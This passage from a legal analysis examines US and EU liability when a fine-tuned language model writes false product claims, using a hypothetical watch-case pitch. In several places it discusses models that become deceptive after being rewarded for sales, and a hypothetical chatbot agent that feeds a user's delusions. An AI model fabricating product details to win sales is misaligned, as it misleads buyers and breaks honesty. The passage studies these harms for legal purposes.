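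The court also rejected LeadClick's defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide. The same defence looks weak for a developer whose own model wrote the words, though courts have not yet settled how the statute applies to AI-generated text.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, would protect developers further. Its paper *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* proposes a presumption that users are liable for the outputs they prompt. A claimant could overcome the presumption where the developer is clearly responsible, for example because it intentionally designed a product for wrongdoing. The firm argues that wider liability would lead developers to restrict their models and give everyone more generic answers. That concern is reasonable for general-purpose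 models, but it has less force after a specific complaint, since a developer can withdraw one customer's tuned model without changing anyone else's. If courts treated intentional design as the main exception, a developer that ignored the complaint might avoid liability under this presumption, even though the FTC's present standard could apply to it.

Developers can also violate Section 5 through their own advertising, in which case the FTC does not need to prove what they knew about their customers. A developer's promise that models tuned on its service will stay truthful may be deceptive if the developer has no evidence for it. In 2025, the agency finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the model to work well only on academic writing, and that independent testing had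 found 53% accuracy on general text. In the watch case, the direct victim of such a promise would be the marketing firm, though the FTC also protects small businesses from deceptive claims.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer-protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation began that summer. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

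The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence, and they are not accusations that either company broke the law. The agency has not publicly alleged that Anthropic or OpenAI is responsible for deceptive models that their customers fine-tuned. The demands reportedly cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds, from Axios's account of an unnamed source, that the agency also asked for marketing materials. That request suggests the FTC is interested in what the companies told the public about their own products. A case about those statements would fit within the 2025 order much more easily than one that blamed a developer for a customer's sales pitch.

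## American product liability and the bills that would change it

Consumer-protection law rarely makes a developer liable if it did not know what its customer was doing. Product liability law can, because a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful and never dealt with the victim. But American courts developed this law for cases such as exploding bottles and faulty cars, and it is an awkward fit for a model that invents the material of a watch case. In autumn 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that existing liability law would do more for AI safety than new rules. However, Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that few precedents establish whether the company that built a model or the one that used it should pay.

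### Is a language model a product?

A claimant first has to show that a product harmed her, and courts have usually treated a book as a product but not the information in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when picking mushrooms, ate them and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the book's contents. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use a chart much as they use a compass.

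The word "silicone" is information, like the page about mushrooms, but the model that wrote it is more like a tool. A claimant would therefore do better to base the claim on the tuned model's tendency to invent details than on the sentence itself.

The law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product, according to Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that a ride-hailing app was a product. In California, a federal judge accepted that some design features of social media platforms were products. A state judge there declined to treat the platforms as products but let negligence claims continue.

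Product liability also requires a sale or some other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that keeps a model in-house and uses it as a sales agent on message boards. If the agent encourages a man's delusions and the man attacks his brother, the brother has no product-liability claim, because the developer never distributed the model. Product liability would also not cover a retailer that trained its own model and used it only to write its own pitches.

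Product liability applies less clearly to free downloads. Ramakrishnan considers it arguable that a developer distributes a model commercially if it gives the weights away for a business advantage, such as making a complementary service more valuable. Without a commercial motive, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply. The developer in the watch case might escape product liability by showing that it released the model purely for research, but it would still have to answer a negligence claim, which doesn't depend on a sale.

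### When the only loss is money

The second obstacle is the *economic loss rule*, which generally bars product-liability claims for pure economic loss, such as the buyer's $25. The Supreme Court explained the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that when a product merely fails to meet the buyer's expectations, the dispute is about what the seller promised, which contract law already covers. It also feared that manufacturers would otherwise face claims for vast sums.

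A class action for thousands of watch-case buyers would run into the same rule, because adding up their losses does not change the kind of loss.

Some false sales claims do lead to injuries. El and Zou's listings were for electronics, and a model could invent a safety feature as easily as it could invent a material. Suppose a model's pitch for a portable charger falsely says the charger switches itself off when full. A customer leaves it plugged in overnight, and it overheats and sets fire to his bedroom. He can seek compensation for his burns and his furniture, though usually not for the charger.

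If the watch-case buyer had the allergic reaction imagined earlier, she would have a fairly simple claim against the shop, even though nothing is physically wrong with the watch case. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) makes a seller liable for physical harm caused by a false statement of an important fact about its product, even if the mistake was innocent. To win a product-defect claim against the marketing firm or the developer, she would have to show that the *model* was defective. She never used the model herself, but American courts generally let bystanders sue over defective products.

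Ramakrishnan would instead relax the limit on claims for financial loss by expanding negligence. Developers would owe a duty of care over economic and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This would probably cover a model that tricked pensioners out of their savings, but not the silicone claim, whose nearest human equivalent is careless copywriting.

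### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came from a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

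In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about ideas or expression in the conversations. In a sales case, the same distinction would separate an objection to the word "silicone", which concerns expression, from an objection to training that never compared pitches with listings, which concerns design.

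Google's position was closer to that of the developer in the watch case. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component of the app and taken a substantial part in integrating it, and Conway let that claim proceed. But Google's alleged involvement went well beyond publishing a model for strangers to download, so the ruling offers little guidance on developers that only publish one.

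Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, according to a George Mason University (2026) presentation on chatbot liability. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The case therefore ended before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or an appeals court could decide whether it was a product.

### Defects in design and in warnings

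American law recognises three kinds of product defect, which concern manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. It is an unlikely basis for a claim about fine-tuning, because the tuned model is what the training was set up to produce. A claim that the design was unsafe or the maker's warnings were inadequate is more promising.

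In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An obvious alternative for the marketing firm was to deduct points for unsupported details, as Wei and colleagues did for forbidden tactics. An alternative for the developer's base model is harder to identify. The newest Qwen model in Domingues and colleagues' tests largely resisted tuning on bad data, but no one has shown that a developer can build a useful base model that stays truthful whatever a customer rewards.

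California is more favourable to claimants. Once a claimant proves that a design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant has to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer can cite the many things a general-purpose model does well. The marketing firm has only its sales results, which may be poor. In El and Zou's sales test, the tuning that most increased misrepresentation won almost no extra customers.

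The design test is also hard to apply to models that change. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* observes that a chatbot safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data, which complicates the idea of a fixed design. With hosted tuning, the harmful version is created months after the developer first offers the base model. A court would have to decide whether the "product" is the base model, the tuned version or the whole service.

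Ramakrishnan argues that the word "design" can distract jurors from what went wrong. If a developer's staff should have monitored a customer's fine-tuning and did not, no change to the model's design would have fixed the problem. In a negligence claim, the jury can ask directly whether the staff took reasonable care. This seems the better approach when a developer accepted the marketing firm's file without looking at it.

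A warning claim may be easier to win than a design claim. The developer could have told customers that training on sales or clicks can increase false claims, and advised them to compare pitches with listings before and after tuning. Such a warning costs almost nothing. The claimant must also show that the warning would have made a difference, but Ramakrishnan notes that courts have eased this burden with a "heeding presumption", which assumes that people follow adequate warnings. The developer could try to rebut it by showing that the marketing firm already knew of the risk and carried on because the pitches sold well.

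### The base model as a component

A *component supplier* makes a part that another company builds into a finished product. Under the *Restatement*, the supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

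Patients tested the limits of this rule in the 1990s after their jaw implants broke down. A company called Vitek had made the implants with Teflon from DuPont. In 1996, a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon was safe for many other purposes and the danger came from Vitek's decision to put it in a joint that grinds and bears weight. A developer would similarly describe its base model as a sound material that the marketing firm used badly.

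The replay tests described earlier can help show whether the base model was sound. If it already invented materials in 2% of its pitches, the buyer can argue that the component was defective before the firm fine-tuned it. If it never did so in 1,000 attempts at the watch listing, she would probably have to rely on the developer's participation.

Under the *Restatement*'s commentary, a supplier can participate substantially by helping to redesign the finished product so that the component fits, or by helping to choose the right component. Technical services or advice alone are not enough. A developer that only publishes weights has not participated at all. A hosting developer runs the training, but with a standard automated service, the marketing firm still chooses the data and defines success. A court could reasonably treat that service as the rental of a machine. That conclusion should change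 if the developer's engineers help design the reward or select the winning pitches.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, applies the component cases to AI and treats fine-tuning as a separate stage. It proposes that courts consider the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures are most efficient, the setting in which the system runs, whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use and risk, and how far each company took part in the harmful outcome. In the watch case, most of these factors favour holding the marketing firm responsible, because it chose the reward and could have caught the fabrication with a simple check. Expertise may favour holding the developer responsible, especially if the firm is small. The factors have no fixed weights, so two courts could reasonably reach different conclusions on the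 same facts.

Blaming suppliers too readily may also lead them to stop selling. After the implant lawsuits, some companies stopped selling materials to makers of medical implants, and in 1998 Congress limited those suppliers' liability. Developers might likewise refuse small customers who bring in little money. But examining every implant would have been expensive for DuPont, whereas a hosting developer already has the training file on its own computers.

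### Changes after the sale

Manufacturers have a further defence if someone alters the product after it leaves their control. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine so that the machine could make beads on a string. A worker's hand went through the hole and was badly hurt. New York's highest court rejected his design claim against the manufacturer. The court held that a manufacturer is not responsible for a change that destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

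A developer would compare sales training to the hole cut in the moulding machine's gate, arguing that its model was reasonably truthful until the marketing firm trained some of that truthfulness away. But the machine's manufacturer did not sell a service for modifying the gate. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim continue over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the manufacturer had deliberately built it for use without the guard. A developer that advertises fine-tuning looks more like the forklift's manufacturer.

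*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) limits the defence in another way. Luis Liriano, aged 17, lost his hand in a supermarket's meat grinder after someone removed the guard. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but learned that customers were taking guards off and started putting warnings on later machines. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about foreseeable changes even when those changes defeat a claim that the design was defective, partly because adding a warning costs much less than redesigning a machine. The duty can continue after the sale if the manufacturer learns of new dangers.

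This rule suits downloaded models well. A developer cannot recall copies of its weights, but it can add a warning to the download page when research reveals a risk. However, the developer's share of liability may be small. The jury in Liriano's case initially assigned 5% of the fault to Hobart and 95% to the supermarket.

The developer can also argue that its customer was an expert. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier need not warn end users if it warns its immediate customer, or sells to one that knows or should know of the particular danger, and reasonably relies on that customer to pass the warning on. Special Electric lost even though it had supplied the asbestos to Johns-Manville, a large company with long experience of the material. There was evidence that a Special Electric salesperson had told customers that this type of asbestos was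 safer than others, when it was more dangerous.

A marketing firm that tunes models for a living should know that a model can invent details. It may not know that rewarding the model for sales makes this worse, especially if the firm has little technical skill. The developer would have a strong defence if it had specifically warned the firm about training on sales. If the developer's sales team had promised that tuned models stay accurate, its position would be much like Special Electric's.

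### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would remove both obstacles at the start of a product claim by treating every AI system as a product and defining harm to include "financial or reputational injury". Under the bill, the watch-case buyer could sue in federal court over her $25, alone or as part of a class, and ask for lawyers' fees.

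She could bring four claims against a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and strict liability for a defective and "unreasonably dangerous" condition. The strict liability claim is uncertain because the bill does not explain how a model that misdescribes watch cases could be dangerous, so she would probably rely on careless design.

The marketing firm may also count as a developer. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and it lists fine-tuning and the choice of training data as parts of "design". On that reading, the firm would be liable for its own careless tuning. The original developer would still count as a developer, since one system can have several.

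Responsibility moves away from the original developer only after a *substantial modification*. The bill defines this as a deliberate change by a deployer that was "not authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer" when the product left the developer's control, and that altered the product's purpose, use, function or design. Fine-tuning a model for sales easily meets the second condition, but the first is much harder to meet.

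If the marketing firm tunes the model through the developer's own service, the developer authorises the change and carries it out. It may be impossible to say when the model "left the control of the developer", because a hosted model never does. The developer then could not use the tuning as a defence, and a shop that had tuned the model itself would not take on the developer's liability by substantially modifying it.

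A developer has a slightly stronger defence when others download its weights, because it could publish them under a licence that forbids training for sales. But on the most natural reading of the bill, the defence covers only changes that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, so a ban would not help a developer that expected people to ignore it. A developer that released a model after El and Zou published would struggle to show that it had not anticipated sales training. Under the bill, a use the developer intends is also neither a modification nor a misuse. If the developer names no intended use, a court must infer one from its target market and method of distribution, so advertising a model to marketers would count against the developer.

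Even a change that qualifies as a substantial modification protects the original developer only from strict liability, and only for harm that the modification "solely" caused. People can still sue the developer for careless design or inadequate warnings. The bill is much less favourable to developers than *Robinson*, where the manufacturer was not liable on the design claim even if it could have foreseen the change.

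The AI LEAD Act would reverse the shop's position under consumer law. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss a deployer such as the shop on request, unless it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. The buyer could still bring consumer-law claims against the shop, because the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the shop can be liable in its place, which is a risk of using a free model from an obscure foreign developer.

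The bill would make contract terms between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited liability, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would also apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct, so developers could face claims about model weights they released years before.

The bill's main weakness is that its drafters seem to have considered only two parties, developers and deployers. Only a deployer can make a substantial modification, and the bill defines a deployer as someone who "uses or operates" the system. A marketing firm that tunes a model and hands it over may do neither. The firm could then be a developer because it designed part of the system, but its tuning could not count as the substantial modification that relieves the original developer of liability. Lawmakers could fix this by naming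 fine-tuners in the definition and by saying whether permission to tune a model covers tuning it with any reward.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill makes the original developer the manufacturer unless the developer proves that a third party's "substantial alteration" caused the harm. It states that "routine fine-tuning" is not a substantial alteration, and neither is any change that the developer knew or should have known its release would enable.

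This leaves almost no exception for downloadable models, since a main purpose of publishing the weights is to let other people change them. The bill counts companies that fine-tune models for resale as distributors, so the marketing firm could be liable alongside the developer. A developer that paid damages to the buyer could recover a share from the firm, but could not enforce a contract requiring the firm to cover all of the developer's liability. Like California's AB 316, the bill also rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously.

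The Institute's justification is that developers of the most powerful models have practically exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. This argument is persuasive for faults in the base model but weaker for the silicone claim, because the marketing firm chose to reward winning pitches without checking them, and a developer that published weights had no access to that choice.

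The bill might not cover the watch case. It applies only to models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure if they operated without meaningful human control, which probably excludes the small models that El and Zou tuned. It also leaves each state's ordinary product-liability rules in place and does not mention purely financial losses, so the economic loss rule would still apply to a buyer who lost only $25. Developers would have to keep records for six years, but the marketing firm would not unless it was itself a frontier developer.

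Under *Robinson*, a foreseeable change can still defeat a design claim, whereas under both bills the original developer stays responsible for foreseeable changes. The EU's new product-liability rules also take account of what the original manufacturer foresaw. The bills' approach makes sense if the developer can do something about the changes it foresees. It is harsher on a developer that can foresee misuse in general but cannot detect or stop it.

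### Strict liability and narrower proposals

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The watch-case buyer fits that description. But the draft is about harm by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and a model that only writes pitches for employees to publish may not count as an agent.

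Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged a Senate subcommittee to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Strict liability would spare claimants the expense of proving what a careful developer would have done.

Ramakrishnan points out that developers who host their models keep logs that can show which model caused a harm, while someone harmed by a downloaded model may never be able to prove where it came from. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer releasing models for download, which leaves less evidence. Negligence law offsets this incentive because courts consider whether the riskier release was reasonable, which they don't do under strict liability. A rule intended to make developers more careful about fine-tuning could thus encourage them to let it happen where they can't see it.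 Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring fine-tuners to record which base model they used.

Hawley's second bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, concerns AI agents that break into computer systems. According to Roll Call, it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. On 1 October, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, while Roll Call called it upcoming. The bill would not cover a false sales claim. Its division of liability between designers and users could be a pattern for other harms, though it would again leave unclear whether a fine-tuner counts as a designer or a user.

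New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is broader in subject. Giella explains in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026) that it would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers both developers and businesses that make chatbots available, and it includes customer-service bots. If the shop's chatbot told a customer that the charger switched itself off, both the shop and the companies behind the chatbot might be liable for his burns. A customer who read the same claim in a written pitch would not be a chatbot user. The bill passed its first committee 5–1 with one abstention, and was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November 2026.

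MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes similar bills in Illinois and New York that would treat AI as a product, and proposals elsewhere to make developers and deployers jointly liable. Some states would instead protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. This protection could help the marketing firm if it had tested its tuned model, but a general risk policy with no mention of accuracy should not be enough.

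### State duties and federal override

Colorado and Texas have enacted statutes that divide duties between developers and deployers, but neither helps much with deceptive sales pitches. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required both groups to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Lawmakers postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower statute that takes effect in January 2027. Under the new statute, developers mainly have to document their systems for deployers, and deployers have to notify the people affected. It does not cover decisions about how to word an advertisement.

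The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intention of causing certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or crime, or discriminating unlawfully. False advertising is not among those harms, and when fine-tuning for sales or votes makes a model deceptive, there is usually no such intention. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a developer is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a forbidden way. A Texan who bought the watch case would have a stronger claim under the state's ordinary consumer-protection statute.

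Congress may limit what states can do. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had not published the text by mid-September 2026. In the House, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft in June that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

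A third draft, the Trump America AI Act, is closer to the AI LEAD Act and would treat deployers that substantially modify a system as developers. It would override some state AI regulation, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that a general exception may preserve ordinary state law, including consumer protection. The wording of that exception could matter more to the watch-case buyer than any new federal duty. If Congress overrode only AI-specific statutes, a bill like New Jersey's could not take effect, but claims like Garcia's would survive because they rest on general product-liability law. If Congress also overrode general law, the buyer could lose her state claims and gain only a federal duty about catastrophes, which would not cover a false claim about silicone.

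## European rules on when a fine-tuner becomes the responsible maker

The American bills would generally keep the original developer responsible for changes it could foresee. In the European Union, the AI Act determines which companies owe duties to regulators, such as documenting a model, and the revised Product Liability Directive determines which companies pay when a defective product injures someone. Under both laws, a company that changes a product enough can take on its maker's responsibilities, but they measure the change differently. The marketing firm in the watch case falls far short of the AI Act's threshold, but it could still be a manufacturer under the directive.

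### Models and systems

Under the AI Act, a *model* is the trained mathematical object, and a *system* adds what people need to use it, such as a page where an employee pastes in a listing and receives a pitch. A company that builds a tuned model into such a tool becomes the provider of the system. The provider has few duties unless the system is high-risk, a category for uses such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. Among these few duties, Hacker and Holweg mention transparency and teaching staff about AI, neither of which requires sales copy to be true.

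Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

### When Article 25 moves a provider's duties

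Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it generally has to cooperate with the new provider.

A company can trigger this rule without training anything. Hacker and Holweg argue that an employer whose personnel department uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the results. The marketing firm could retrain every part of a model and remain outside Article 25, because writing product pitches is not a high-risk use. Systems intended to influence voting are high-risk, so a political campaign that retrained a model for that purpose could fall under the article.

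The Act's definition of a substantial modification also fits the watch case poorly. It covers a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. A tool for writing pitches never needs one, so there is no original assessment to compare the change with.

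Hacker and Holweg would apply the branding rule to general-purpose models by analogy. A company that called its tool "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider, but one that chose a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" would not. This distinction is hard to defend because the Act's definition of a provider, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* reproduces it, covers a company's trademark as well as its name, and a fantasy name can be a trademark.

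Most high-risk duties do not apply yet. In 2026, the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package postponed the deadline for complying with the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE. The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but the EU's legislators chose fixed dates. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the AI supply chain.

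The duties for general-purpose models already apply. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from companies and fine them.

### One third of the original training

Article 25 covers high-risk systems, and no article of the Act explains when fine-tuning a general-purpose model makes someone its provider. The only direct guidance is in Recital 109, part of the Act's introductory text. It says that when a company modifies or fine-tunes a model, its duties should be limited to that change.

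Hacker and Holweg think the recital also covers outsiders who tune a model, though it could be read as applying only to original developers that update their own models. Their reason is that the original developer often does not know that anyone is tuning its model. In their example, an organisation trains a powerful model on hate speech. If outsiders could never become providers, no one would have to assess the risks of the new version.

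According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

Engineers usually estimate that work with a simple formula:

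operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it reads. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction.

For example, a developer might train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, making it similar to the Llama model that El and Zou tuned. The marketing firm might then fine-tune it with one pass over 1,024 pitches of 500 tokens each.

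| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The firm's tuning | 512,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The firm's tuning is about ten million times too small to make the firm a provider. The firm would have to train the model on ten billion pitches to reach the threshold. Even if reinforcement learning made the tuning a thousand times larger, it would still be about ten thousand times too small.

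If a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model, its own computation is compared with a fixed figure instead. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that this figure is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The marketing firm's fine-tuning would still use less than a millionth of the lower figure.

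*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines call the one-third figure an "indicative criterion". A smaller modification could therefore still make a fine-tuner a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the figure more firmly, as the specific point at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider, and adds that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. The looser reading would probably not change the marketing firm's position, because a model that writes slightly more appealing pitches has gained no significant new capability.

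Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not settle whether repeated rounds of tuning count together, and it advises companies to keep a running total. This could matter to a large company that retrains a model for years, but the marketing firm would need to repeat its job ten million times for the total to matter.

The computing threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is close to useless as a measure of deception. El and Zou's brief tuning increased false claims in several tests, while a company could use vast amounts of computing to make a model more accurate.

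### Adding a review of consequences

Hacker and Holweg responded to a consultation draft of the guidelines that contained the same one-third figure. They would keep the figure but add a second test, under which a fine-tuner also becomes a provider if a review finds that the change creates major risks. They call the combination "compute and consequence scanning".

The review draws on a method engineers use to find how a process could fail. The fine-tuner lists the possible failures and the people each would affect, then considers how serious, likely and easy to detect each failure is. Tuning on carefully selected industrial data would usually pass, but tuning on biased data would not, even if the dataset were small. Hacker and Holweg cite research on emergent misalignment as evidence that a little training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

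It is uncertain whether the marketing firm would become a provider under their test. In one passage, they require "major risks", and an invented watch-case material probably isn't one. In another, they would treat a modification as substantial if it substantially increases any relevant risk, such as inaccurate content, but they do not say how large the increase has to be. In the largest increase El and Zou found, sales misrepresentation rose by more than half, but from a very low starting point.

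The training method matters too. Hacker and Holweg think that reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback is generally a substantial modification unless the fine-tuner has evidence that the risks did not grow. They consider brief training on a small dataset generally minor. The method behind the silicone pitch has features of both, because simulated customers chose the winning pitches but the model then learned from a fixed set of examples.

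Someone who reviewed only the training data might miss the problem, because the risk comes from the reward. A useful review would cover how a pitch wins and whether an invented detail could help it win.

Hacker and Holweg's test is a better guide to deception than one based on computing work alone, but it is less predictable. The fine-tuner would also be reviewing itself and would have a commercial reason to find nothing. Hacker and Holweg would let small companies use document templates and a simplified review. For substantial changes, they propose intermediate duties, including a risk assessment before release. This seems more sensible than the present rules, under which a fine-tuner either takes on a model provider's full role or has no duties for the model.

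### Who documents a small change?

If the marketing firm is not a provider, someone else may have to keep the model's documentation up to date. Neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who. Orrick infers that the duty stays with the original provider, even though it did not make the change. The Act does not require companies that tune a model to tell the original provider what they did.

Orrick suggests that developers fill this gap through contracts. A developer could require its customers to report any fine-tuning, supply the necessary documents, allow audits and pay for updating the records. This is easiest when the developer hosts the tuning. When someone downloads a model and tunes it privately, the developer may have nothing to document. The watch-case buyer could then find that no company had a record of the model's training rewarding sales.

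The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties if anyone may freely use, change and share the model. A developer whose licence bans all training for sales could lose this exemption. The guidelines allow reasonable restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but a ban on writing persuasive advertisements for watch cases is unlikely to qualify.

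### The ban on harmful deception

One part of the Act applies regardless of computing work or provider status. Article 5 prohibits certain AI practices, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception" first among them. This ban has applied since February 2025 and covers companies that use an AI system as well as those that supply one. Broadly, it has four elements:

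- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the "objective" or the "effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "effect" matters because no one in the watch case set out to distort anyone's decision. But the first element contains the word "purposefully", so the marketing firm could argue that it trained the model to win sales and that the false claims were accidental. A regulator could reply that the reference to effects would achieve little if regulators always had to prove a deceptive purpose. The regulator has some support, because under the Act's recitals a company need not have intended the harm. The recitals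 also state that ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, provided that it complies with the law.

The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. Losing $25 on the wrong watch case almost certainly does not meet it. The article also refers to harm to a group, so a regulator might add up the losses of thousands of buyers, but it is unclear whether many small losses would be enough. The claim that a portable charger switches itself off is much more serious, because it could lead to a fire.

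Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Victims do not receive that money, and the Act itself gives them no right to compensation, so they have to claim damages under another law.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm from defective products. It explicitly counts software as a product, a point American courts still debate. It covers even software supplied free of charge, as long as the supplier acts in the course of a commercial activity. It exempts only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside such an activity.

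A hobbyist who shares a model online is therefore exempt, but a technology company that gives away its model weights to attract business probably isn't. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software maker's guide to the new law, tentatively takes a similar view of free tools on a company's website.

Article 8(2) makes a company a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it or puts it into service. Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product-safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

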